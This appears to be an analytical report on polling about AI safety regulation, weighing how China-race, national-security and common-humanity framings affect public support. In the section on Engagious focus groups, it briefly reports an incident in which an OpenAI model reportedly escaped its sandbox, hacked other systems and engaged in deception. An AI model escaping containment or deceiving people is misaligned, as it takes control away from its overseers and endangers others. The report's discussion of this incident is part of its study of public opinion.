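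The results by generation suggest that China had something to do with the shift.

| Generation | China's lead is the greater risk | Support for limits before | Support for limits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 73% | 52% | −21 |
| Generation X | 44% | 65% | 46% | −19 |
| Millennials | 41% | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation Z | 23% | 55% | 53% | −2 |

Support for limits fell most among the generations that worried most about China and hardly changed among the youngest voters, who worried least. If asking the question twice had been enough to lower support, it would presumably have lowered it among young voters too. But this is only a correlation across four groups, and fewer than 300 of the respondents belonged to Generation Z. Older voters also started with higher support, so it had more room to fall.

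Party made surprisingly little difference. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% among Republicans and from 64% to 50% among Democrats.

A 16-point fall is large compared with what randomised experiments have found. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, the one message with a detectable effect moved answers about military AI spending by 3 to 6 points. The 2024 fall may be larger because the lack of a control group inflated it, because the question connected China to the policy much more directly, or both. McLaughlin told respondents that slowing down could make China the world leader and then asked whether they wanted to slow down, while Zhang and Dafoe's pro-nationalist text did not mention limits on AI.

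### Choosing between safety and speed

In almost all forced-choice polls, caution comes out ahead of speed.

Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 62% of voters surveyed in March 2025 wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if this slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased risk. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans favoured regulation. Neither option mentioned China, but in the same survey 65% called preserving America's AI lead over China a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. Since 62% and 65% add up to 127%, at least 27% of voters must have supported both strict rules and preserving the lead.

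A year later, the company asked about a trade-off that explicitly involved China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed from 3 to 7 April 2026 still preferred stricter regulation, even if it meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans supported stricter regulation than opposed it.

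Two Fox News polls come closer to testing whether mentioning China changes support. The same two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, ran both, each time surveying about 1,000 registered voters from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, when Fox asked whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, without mentioning China, the split was 80% to 19%. Putting speed or innovation first was therefore no more popular when the question mentioned China. But the polls were five months apart and also worded the careful option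 differently, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect.

Safety rules had their weakest result in a poll that Scott Rasmussen conducted on 9 and 10 March 2026. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows that 43% thought the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% thought it was strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23% weren't sure.

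The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans about China in June 2024. TIME reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

The same poll's better-known finding is that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who feared China could choose that option, so the 75% doesn't show that people put safety ahead of national rivalry. A memo from the advocacy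 group Public Citizen (2026) nevertheless cites the poll under a heading claiming that Americans "Overwhelmingly Reject" the idea that competition with China justifies leaving AI unregulated. By then the poll was almost two years old and predated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's rise to the top of the American app charts, which makes it poor evidence for that claim. The claim may still hold, since the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters again preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered.

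The table puts the results side by side.

| Poll | How China came into the question | Caution or rules | Speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first time | Not mentioned | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second time | Slowing down could make China the leader (asked just before) | 50% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | As a rival to outpace | 50% | 23% |
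| Change Research, March 2025 | Not mentioned | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News in Balara, December 2025 | As a rival to stay ahead of | 80% | 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict rules might make China the leader | 43% | 33% |
| Fox News in Balara, May 2026 | Not mentioned | 80% | 19% |

Support for speed is between 19% and 23% in five of the seven rows. It reaches 33% only where respondents had read that rules or slower development could put China ahead. Naming China as a rival didn't seem to increase support for speed, but telling people that safety would make America lose its lead may have. That would make sense if voters don't already assume that rules mean losing. But the polls differ in many other ways, including whether they offered "not sure" as an option. The April 2026 Change Research survey is also a partial exception, because it linked rules with losing the lead and still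 found a majority for rules.

Polls differ on whether Republicans favour speed over safety more than Democrats do. In 2024, neither the Gingrich-linked poll nor the AI Policy Institute's found a gap between the parties. More recently Republicans have leaned further towards speed, especially those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that in May 2026 MAGA Trump voters split evenly, with 42% for making AI safe and 42% for developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54% put safety first even if that meant China developed faster. Yet Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that in Rasmussen's March poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw light regulation as the bigger risk. With only a few hundred people in each party, that 6-point gap may be chance, but it is not evidence that Republicans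 lean further towards speed.

A widely shared poll found that support for AI guardrails and copyright protection was more common than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors, musicians and writers. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, points out that AI threatens these members' jobs and art. Although the result sounds like a forced choice, the poll compares the popularity of separate opinions, and people can hold all of them. If 80% of the public liked guardrails and 70% wanted to beat China, at least half would want both, and the poll wouldn't show which they would give up.

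### Why a persuasive argument can still lose

The argument about losing to China can change many voters' minds without changing which side has the majority. In the 2024 poll, limits began with a 47-point lead over speed, so nearly 24% of all voters would have had to switch sides to erase it. The China questions produced a shift equivalent to 15% of voters switching.

The same shift could defeat a less popular measure. A costly rule, such as a long pause in development, might start with 52% in favour and 38% against. If support fell 16 points and opposition rose 14, the rule would trail 36% to 52%. No one knows whether a specific rule would lose as much support as "limits" did, but the example shows why an industry lobbyist might keep using an argument that loses in most polls.

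People can also find an argument convincing and still take the other side, as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. In this survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents considered a proposal to test AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated each one before giving a verdict.

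A majority found each of the five arguments against testing convincing, with figures ranging from 59% to 69%. For example, 60% were convinced by the argument that such caution would hurt innovation and make the country miss out on many benefits of AI. Still, 79% then supported the proposal, so at least 39% of the sample must have both found the innovation argument convincing and favoured testing.

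How strongly people reacted helps to explain this. Only 20% found the innovation argument "very" convincing, compared with 33% to 47% for the arguments for testing. Steven Kull, the programme's director, said in a University of Maryland release (2025) that the public was wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development" of AI.

None of the arguments against testing mentioned China, but a similar worry came up over a treaty to ban AI weapons that can fire without a human decision. Opponents argued that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage. They also claimed that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. While 60% found the whole argument convincing, 74% still favoured working towards the treaty. The survey didn't measure support before people heard the arguments, so it can't show how many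 were put off. It does show that a majority can support regulation just after hearing a serious case against it, which is closer to a real political debate than hearing only about China.

The Gingrich-linked poll shows the same kind of overlap. In it, 43% of respondents saw a Chinese lead as the greater risk, but only 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. So at least 10% of the sample, or nearly a quarter of those who feared a Chinese lead more, still did not choose the fastest development. They may have doubted that limits would decide the race, or thought that recklessness was a bad way to win it.

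Some people who accept the argument object only to America acting alone. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberal and conservative men and women used dials to register their reactions to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A few focus groups can't show how common this view is, and the 74% who told McLaughlin they had no trust in Chinese compliance suggest that support for an agreement would be harder to maintain in a real negotiation. But someone who asks a lawmaker "what about China?" may still want rules.

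Republicans who dislike regulation in general also seem to make an exception for AI. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for a progressive campaign group, includes separate questions about regulating business and AI. Among Republicans, 61% worried that the government would regulate business too much and 25% that it would regulate it too little. On AI, 24% worried about too much regulation and 62% about too little. The same people answered both questions, so the sponsor's politics can't easily explain the contrast, although earlier questions about distrust of technology companies may have sharpened it.

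### Sponsors and their questions

Many of the organisations that pay for these polls want a particular answer, and they can get it by choosing the answer options, without inventing data.

The sharpest public dispute about this concerns Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. In March 2026, the firm asked 6,594 people to choose between two options (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Of these, 58% chose to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". Another 20% chose to give technology companies incentives so that "America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if the companies profit while eliminating American jobs.

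ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* criticizes this as a false choice. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that has argued against precautionary rules for AI, objects that the question assumes that workers and companies are in conflict and ignores the evidence that productivity raises living standards. Most people will choose an option that sounds like helping workers over one that sounds like enriching corporations, and ITIF thinks we can't learn anything from this about what they want from AI policy. It also calls the whole presentation a Democratic messaging document, because the final results show which videos increase support for Democrats. ITIF says there is no credible basis for the claim in one of the scripts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

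The criticism of the forced choice is fair. The question attaches job losses to the competitive option, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many people would put winning the race ahead of other goals. The question also isn't about safety rules.

ITIF has weaker support for its claim that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views. According to the presentation, the question about a rigged economy came from a survey in December 2025, and the choice between workers and companies came from a different survey in March 2026. ITIF also quotes a phrase about new technology stacking the deck as if respondents had seen it, but the phrase comes from Blue Rose's summary. And the question about a rigged economy included the opposite answer, that things are "mostly fair for everyone", which 26% chose. Blue Rose doesn't appear to have answered ITIF in public.

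ITIF's objections apply at least as well to industry polls. TechNet's November 2025 survey is the closest thing to an industry-funded poll with the opposite result. It found that 69% of voters were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning the race, and 71% preferred a single national AI policy to "50 individual states mandating their own". Respondents then saw a series of statements, several of them saying that a patchwork of state laws would help foreign rivals or weaken national security. When Morning Consult asked again, support for a single policy rose to 75%.

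A gain of 4 points is small beside the 14 and 16 points in the Gingrich-linked poll. However, the initial 71% may already have included some of the argument's effect, because the pollster had first asked who was leading the race, how concerning a Chinese win would be, and whether faster progress abroad threatened American security. More importantly, TechNet asked who should make the rules, not how strict they should be, so a voter who wants tough safety tests for the whole country would give the answer TechNet was hoping for.

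The association also overstated its own data in its summary, which says that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The survey question was about "national security standards", which few people would want a city council to set.

Demand Progress polled on almost the same days and got a very different result, with 52% saying states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% saying they should not. Both polls can be accurate, because TechNet made people choose between one policy and fifty, while Demand Progress asked whether to take a power away from the states. When Demand Progress offered a compromise, 53% chose a federal minimum that states could add to and 34% chose a single national standard.

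Demand Progress asked voters about a Republican plan to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. It told them that Republicans said AI progress was essential for national security, and that Democrats said the bill should not carry "unrelated and unpopular provisions". Voters preferred the Democratic argument by 48% to 30%, but Republicans sided with their own party by 44% to 32%. Because the question attached party labels to both arguments and included the word "unpopular" in one, it measures party loyalty as much as the appeal of national security.

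Results deserve more trust when they are awkward for the sponsor. The strongest example is again the Gingrich-linked poll, whose sponsor, America's New Majority Project, warned that limiting AI at home may let China take the lead. In its advice on using the data, the group said that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but admitted that rapid development was still a minority position.

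## Does presenting AI safety as national security or a national project raise support?

Supporters of AI rules can also appeal to national security, by arguing that testing an American AI model before its release helps protect the country from terrorists or a hostile state who could use it to design a biological weapon. This argument might persuade voters who distrust regulation, but the survey that comes closest to testing it offers little evidence that it would. Of the survey's eight questions about federal oversight of AI, the one most plainly about national security drew the least support.

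### Two questions about testing

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question described a federal government effort with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release. The tests would "focus on national security risks", such as whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Government testing was supported by 59% and opposed by 23%. Another question described a bill in Congress that would require the companies to run safety tests themselves before release, which 71% supported and 13% opposed.

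It would be easy to conclude that talking about national security costs 12 points. But the two questions differ in several other ways:

- Government experts do the testing in the first question, and companies do it in the second.
- The first describes an arrangement between the government and the companies, the second a legal duty. In the same survey 65% preferred required review to voluntary review, so some people may have found the first arrangement too weak.
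- Critics in the first question warn that testing could "slow down American AI development". In the second they warn about innovation and don't mention America.
- The first was the opening question about AI. Respondents reached the second after 20 others, including one about the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The second question also contained security language. Its wording included the claim that the tests would ensure bad actors couldn't weaponise the systems, and supporters' argument that the bill would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. So neither the 71% nor the rest of the survey shows how much support the bill would have had without that language.

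The AI Policy Institute's account of the survey mentions "split-sample experiments", which normally means that random parts of the sample saw different wordings. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that all 1,007 people answered both testing questions. Asking each question of a different random half of the sample would have removed the order problem, and a 12-point gap would have been clear even with a margin of error of about 8 points. This design still wouldn't have shown which of the other differences mattered.

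Two other questions in the survey allow a better comparison. Both asked respondents to choose between a lighter approach and a government review of advanced models before release. In one, the review would look for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and the alternative was to help American companies develop AI quickly. In the other, the review would resemble the one for new drugs, and the alternative was to rely mostly on companies' own tests. Support for the review was 69% in the security version and 68% in the drug version.

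That is almost no difference, but the poll was not an experiment. Everyone answered the two questions one after the other, and wanting to be consistent may have made their answers more alike. The security version also began by telling respondents that some officials wanted to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", so the security argument might have raised support while the race argument lowered it by a similar amount.

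| Proposal, as the AI Policy Institute described it | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national-security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review, as for other products that could affect public safety | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Companies must run safety tests, partly to stop adversaries exploiting AI | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Review for cyberattacks, bioweapons and similar risks, chosen over speed | 69% | 74% | 62% |
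| Review like that for new drugs, chosen over light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Companies must keep foreign governments out of their AI systems | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% |

### Do Republicans respond more to security?

A bill requiring companies to run tests had the support of 72% of both Republicans and Democrats. Government security testing had less support in both parties, at 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The higher Republican figure does not show that security language wins over conservatives, because the party gap appeared only when support was 7 points lower among Republicans and 16 points lower among Democrats than it was for the bill.

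Democrats may have been thinking about who would run the tests. In the survey, 94% of them disapproved of Donald Trump, whose administration employs the government experts. But distrust of Trump can't be the whole explanation. In the next question, respondents were told that White House officials were considering an executive order on safety reviews, and 64% of Democrats supported the reviews, almost the same as the 66% of Republicans.

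The gap may also be partly due to chance. With about 350 people in each party, and allowing for the weighting, its margin of error is roughly 10 points. The gap nearly disappeared when the AI Policy Institute divided the same answers by 2024 vote instead of party, with 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Kamala Harris voters in favour. In the choice between speed and a review for cyberattacks and bioweapons, support for the review was 12 points higher among Democrats than Republicans.

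The institute slightly understates party differences. It calls export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, at 11 points, but its own topline results show a 17-point gap on whether a temporary ban on more powerful AI would be better than no regulation. It also says in a heading that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but only 61% of them preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. These are still majorities, and they don't change the main finding that Republicans support a good deal of oversight.

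A month earlier, 77% of Republican voters had supported a similar proposal, compared with 65% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran with 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, asked about a plan to test advanced AI for national-security risks before its public release. The nonprofit, which campaigns on AI policy, attributed the plan to President Trump and gave no argument against it. Respondents had also just answered a question about whether foreign adversaries and terrorists could exploit AI to harm Americans. Any of these could have raised support, and which one did matters to advocates, who can choose to mention terrorists but can't count on Trump's endorsement.

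The same Republicans also chose between two remarks by men in Trump's circle. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." They preferred Bessent's remark by 71% to 12%. Neither man mentioned an enemy, so the result shows that Republicans will support a safety message that doesn't name one, at least when a Republican official delivers it.

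### How many people fear an attack?

Most Americans already think it likely that other countries will use AI against the United States. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 87% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. The figure was 76% in a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,000 registered voters, but that poll asked about foreign "actors" harming the country rather than governments attacking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Poll: Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks* adds that national security came first when voters were asked which AI issues the administration should address. This result supports the group's own call for Congress to do more about these risks.

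A message about foreign attacks can't do much to spread a belief that 87% of people already hold, but it could remind them of it or persuade them that a particular rule would help. A speaker who only describes the threat may leave out what the audience doesn't know, which is how a rule would help.

The belief is also common across demographic groups, so it can't easily explain why some groups support testing more than others. Americans are more divided on whether AI will make national-security risks worse (41%) or better (37%). Vigers and Lall found that adults under 40, women and Democrats were more pessimistic. If this pessimism led directly to support for security testing, these groups should have supported it most, but they were less supportive in the AI Policy Institute's survey a year later. In that survey, 51% of voters under 35 supported government testing for security risks, compared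 with 64% of those aged 65 and over, and 55% of women supported it, compared with 64% of men.

The difference between women and men is almost entirely in how many were unsure, since 23% of women and 22% of men opposed the testing. These comparisons are between groups in two separate polls, so they don't rule out a link between fear and support among individuals. But they make it less likely that alarm about national security is the main reason people support testing.

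*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. This is a correlation, and the risk they had in mind could be anything from unemployment to war. In the study's conjoint experiment, people preferred international to national regulation, and this preference was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, so military danger does not necessarily make people want their country to act alone.

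### Rules at home or restrictions on rivals?

Someone who fears a foreign attack might want American companies to test their models or keep China from getting them. She might also want the United States to build more powerful AI weapons, which would ease her fear without making AI any safer.

When Gallup first asked Americans about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, 39% supported it and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Gallup changed the question and did not randomly assign respondents to different messages, but the effect is large and in the expected direction. Respondents weren't being inconsistent, because the new question also gave them a new reason to want the weapons.

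Many Americans still support restraint, however. In the University of Maryland survey, 74% favoured working towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, including the risk that the weapons would get out of control. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) supported the treaty about equally. Many people may want a ban but also want the US to have these weapons if the ban fails.

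On civilian AI, restrictions on rivals were no more popular than domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 64% supported export controls on AI technology for adversaries, compared with 59% for government security testing and 71% for the bill requiring companies to run tests. Among Republicans, export controls and the testing bill each had 72% support. Requiring companies to protect their systems from foreign governments had 70% support. That rule would restrict American companies, but a voter who cares only about rivals could still support it.

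When the institute asked about goals instead of policies, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose freedom for developers to innovate. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in a separate survey of 1,023 likely voters a week later, about two-thirds again put keeping AI from adversaries ahead of faster innovation. The first version of the question combined two aims that could conflict, because developing AI as fast as possible is one way to maintain a strategic advantage.

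None of these polls made people choose between rules for American companies and restrictions on foreign ones, and many respondents supported both. In the May poll of Republicans, 83% were concerned that adversaries or terrorists could exploit AI, and 71% said the law should require independent security testing, so at least 54% held both views. The polls therefore give no sign that fear of foreigners reduces support for rules at home, though they can't show that it increases support either.

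### What moved conservatives and liberals

Focus groups can suggest why a message works, which polls rarely do. Engagious held its dial tests with conservatives and liberals in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants reacted to a script supporting AI safety rules and an opposing one about AI's benefits.

The safety script began with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, and moved on to the danger that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or that AI itself might threaten humans. It then proposed six measures:

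- tests by the Department of Energy
- incident reports by AI labs
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Only the chip controls were directly about foreign rivals. In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

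Participants were harder to persuade about the catastrophes themselves. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a restricted test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure.

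The story is about an American company's AI getting out of control, and it involves no hostile state or terrorist. If the story is what made conservatives take catastrophic risk more seriously, then a real example helped the case for AI safety more than famous names had, without any appeal to national security.

Conservatives accepted government regulation "grudgingly". They preferred specific measures to the idea of more regulation because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. The claim that AI is dehumanising scored well with both groups, and slightly better with liberals.

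Conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. This fear leads most directly to export controls. But conservatives still accepted rules at home, and the men who doubted that China would restrain itself mostly wanted a binding agreement.

Focus groups are small, and participants hear one another's opinions and may go along with a confident neighbour. Engagious also made several changes between rounds: it added the Hugging Face story, replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the one about dehumanisation, and openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The story probably caused much of the improvement, since participants reacted to it so strongly, but the other changes might have contributed. Testing whether security language helps would require randomly assigning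 people to scripts with and without it.

### Experiments on security and technology

*Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Singer, 2024), studies how people respond to threats involving new technology. One of its three studies examines which technology British people choose to buy while the United States and China compete. Another tests whether people in Taiwan will bear economic costs to protect the island's position in the semiconductor industry. The third examines Israeli attitudes during conflicts with Hamas after the Iron Dome missile defence system had made rocket attacks much less deadly. The thesis uses original survey experiments as well as natural experiments, in which real events affect some people and not others roughly at random.

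None of the three studies is about AI safety rules, so none directly tests whether this framing raises support for them. But opponents of regulation often object to its cost, and the Taiwanese study is relevant to that objection. Singer found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced a technological contest with an adversary. If the same is true of Americans, the cost of safety testing might matter less to them once they see testing as a defence against an adversary. They might equally choose to pay for faster development instead, depending on which policy they believed would protect them.

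Singer's Israeli study gives another reason for caution, because it found that people still responded hawkishly to threats when better missile defences protected them from physical harm. By analogy, a speaker who alarms voters about Chinese AI attacks might persuade them to accept safety tests as a defence, but they might still demand action against China. Missile defence is very different from software testing, so this is only a possibility that needs testing.

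### AI safety as a national project

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether presenting AI safety as a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme raises support for safety rules. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment used the phrase "Manhattan Project", but to describe China's effort to build AI, as a warning to Americans.

The closest American evidence is a question in the AI Policy Institute's June survey about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI systems for security risks. Respondents read supporters' argument that giving the center a permanent basis in law would keep America in the lead on global AI standards and stop safety testing from changing with each administration. Sixty-four percent supported the proposal, including 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Support was almost identical, at 65%, for a formal safety review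 described without reference to American leadership. The comparison only hints at the effect of framing because the policies were different, but the appeal to national leadership did not clearly raise support.

*UK Compass*, a British study by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, tested a message closer to a national mission. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the study in November and December 2025. Everyone heard five messages about AI policy in random order and rated their persuasiveness on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50. After each message ended, they also gave it a considered rating.

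One message promised to make the UK "a leader for trusted AI" through a flexible, pro-innovation approach with clear, risk-based rules. It had the highest rating of the five messages after ten seconds, at 62.5, but the lowest considered rating, at 67.1. A message about an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems had a considered rating of 72.7, and one about protecting writers and artists from AI companies had 75.4. The "trusted AI" message was the only one that Conservative voters rated higher than Labour voters did. Green voters gave it 59.3, which *UK Compass* describes as active dislike, although 59.3 is above the middle of the scale.

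*UK Compass* attributes the weak result to the message naming no one to hold responsible, no concrete harm and no clear remedy. That may be right, but the message also praised innovation when the public wanted more protection. A mission to build the world's safest AI, with a named agency and a deadline, might do better. The scores only rank the messages by how persuasive people found them. Support for a policy was not compared with and without the messages, so we can't tell whether any of them raised it.

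Another of the five messages opened with patriotic language about British workers before calling for unions to have a say in how employers use AI. The patriotism seems to have added nothing to the usual early rise in the slider, which started at 50. The report emphasizes the 12-point rise in the first ten seconds, to 61.9, but the openings about copyright and the regulator reached 61.8 and 61.4 in the same time. In later focus groups, an employment lawyer in London advised, "Keep the substance. Lose the flag," and some professionals objected to the opening while agreeing with the policy.

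The British study included one randomised test of national appeals. It measured how important people thought AI sovereignty was, meaning Britain not having to depend on foreign AI, rather than their support for safety rules. People saw either a neutral version of the question, one about dependence on American technology, or one about developing AI "before China does". The American version raised the share who considered sovereignty important by 10 points, and the Chinese version raised it by 2. At least in Britain, the appeal of a national AI project seems to depend partly on which country it is meant to guard against.

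## Do appeals to all humanity persuade more than appeals to the nation?

Nobody has shown that appeals to all humanity win more support for AI safety rules than appeals to the nation. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment seems to be the only one that compared the two, and its common-humanity message had no detectable effect. Later researchers have mostly asked people whether they agree with a statement, or have tested warnings about humanity without a national message for comparison.

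### Five quotations without names

Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, showing them quotations from five public figures in random order and without the speakers' names. The results came out in January 2026.

| Speaker | Main claim | Appeals to | View of AI | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | All people | Cautious | 60% |
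| Senator Josh Hawley | AI hurts working people and undermines America | The nation | Hostile | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | All people | Favourable | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | The nation | Favourable | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | All people | Favourable | 32% |

Average agreement was 43% for the three quotations that appealed to all humanity and 40% for the two that appealed to the nation, which is hardly a difference. The Pope's universal appeal drew 25 points more agreement than Sacks's national one, but Andreessen, who came last, also made a universal appeal. He called AI quite possibly the best thing "our civilization has ever created" and its development a duty to "our children". The speakers' views of AI explain the ranking much better than the type of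 appeal does, since the two critical or cautious quotations came first and the three enthusiastic ones last.

Hawley's quotation is as patriotic as Sacks's but describes AI as a threat to the country rather than a race to win, and it got 9 points more agreement than Sacks's. So patriotic language does not seem to put people off when the speaker is criticising AI.

The fairest comparison is between the Pope and Hawley, because both were wary of AI. The Pope's 16-point lead could still come from what he asked for. He wanted developers to build systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", which is hard to object to. Hawley accused AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite", a claim that many people who worry about AI would not accept.

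Agreeing with a quotation is also different from being persuaded by it. A voter who agrees with the Pope may have held the same view for years, and reading the quotation may not have changed her opinion of any law. Toscano and Stone randomised the order of the quotations so that none would benefit from its position, but they did not show different quotations to different groups and compare the groups' support for safety rules. The ratings also don't show how people would react if they knew who was speaking, as they usually do in politics.

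The large share of people who took no side may matter more to a campaigner than the ranking of the quotations. For Sacks's quotation, 21% disagreed and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. The neutral share was also 44% for Altman's. Only Andreessen's quotation came close to splitting the public, with 31% disagreeing.

Toscano and Stone chose the quotations, and their institute had campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. They say they tried to word the survey neutrally, and some respondents complained that it favoured the industry. But they picked the Sacks quotation because it was typical of the view that America should lead and remove all obstacles. A milder speaker who wanted America to lead in safe AI might have done better.

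### Extinction as a global priority

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that used a purer version of the universal-humanity frame. It mentioned no country and called for treating the threat of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

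A few days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with the statement. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. Yet 68% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support specific policies, and that some who disagreed might still want action.

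The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the reasons of the 31% who disagreed this time:

- 36% said other problems mattered more, and many named climate change.
- 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction.
- 22% thought AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% said humans would stay in control of it.
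- 9% pointed to its benefits.

Some respondents gave more than one reason. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). One respondent had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to transcribe a text message reliably. Objections like the last one were based on 2023 technology and have probably become less common.

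None of the themes Rethink Priorities listed was about putting America first. People objected to the comparison with nuclear war or to the word "extinction", not to the idea of a shared global priority. This suggests a campaigner could win over some of them by describing a less extreme danger, without making the appeal more national. But people rarely list everything that influences them, and an open question about extinction doesn't prompt them to think about China.

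No one seems to have put the same sentence to a national sample recently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused it at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but people who attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical of the public. Newer polls use other wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. The rise from 59% to 73% doesn't show that opinion changed, because it's easier to be concerned about a danger than to rank it with nuclear war. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

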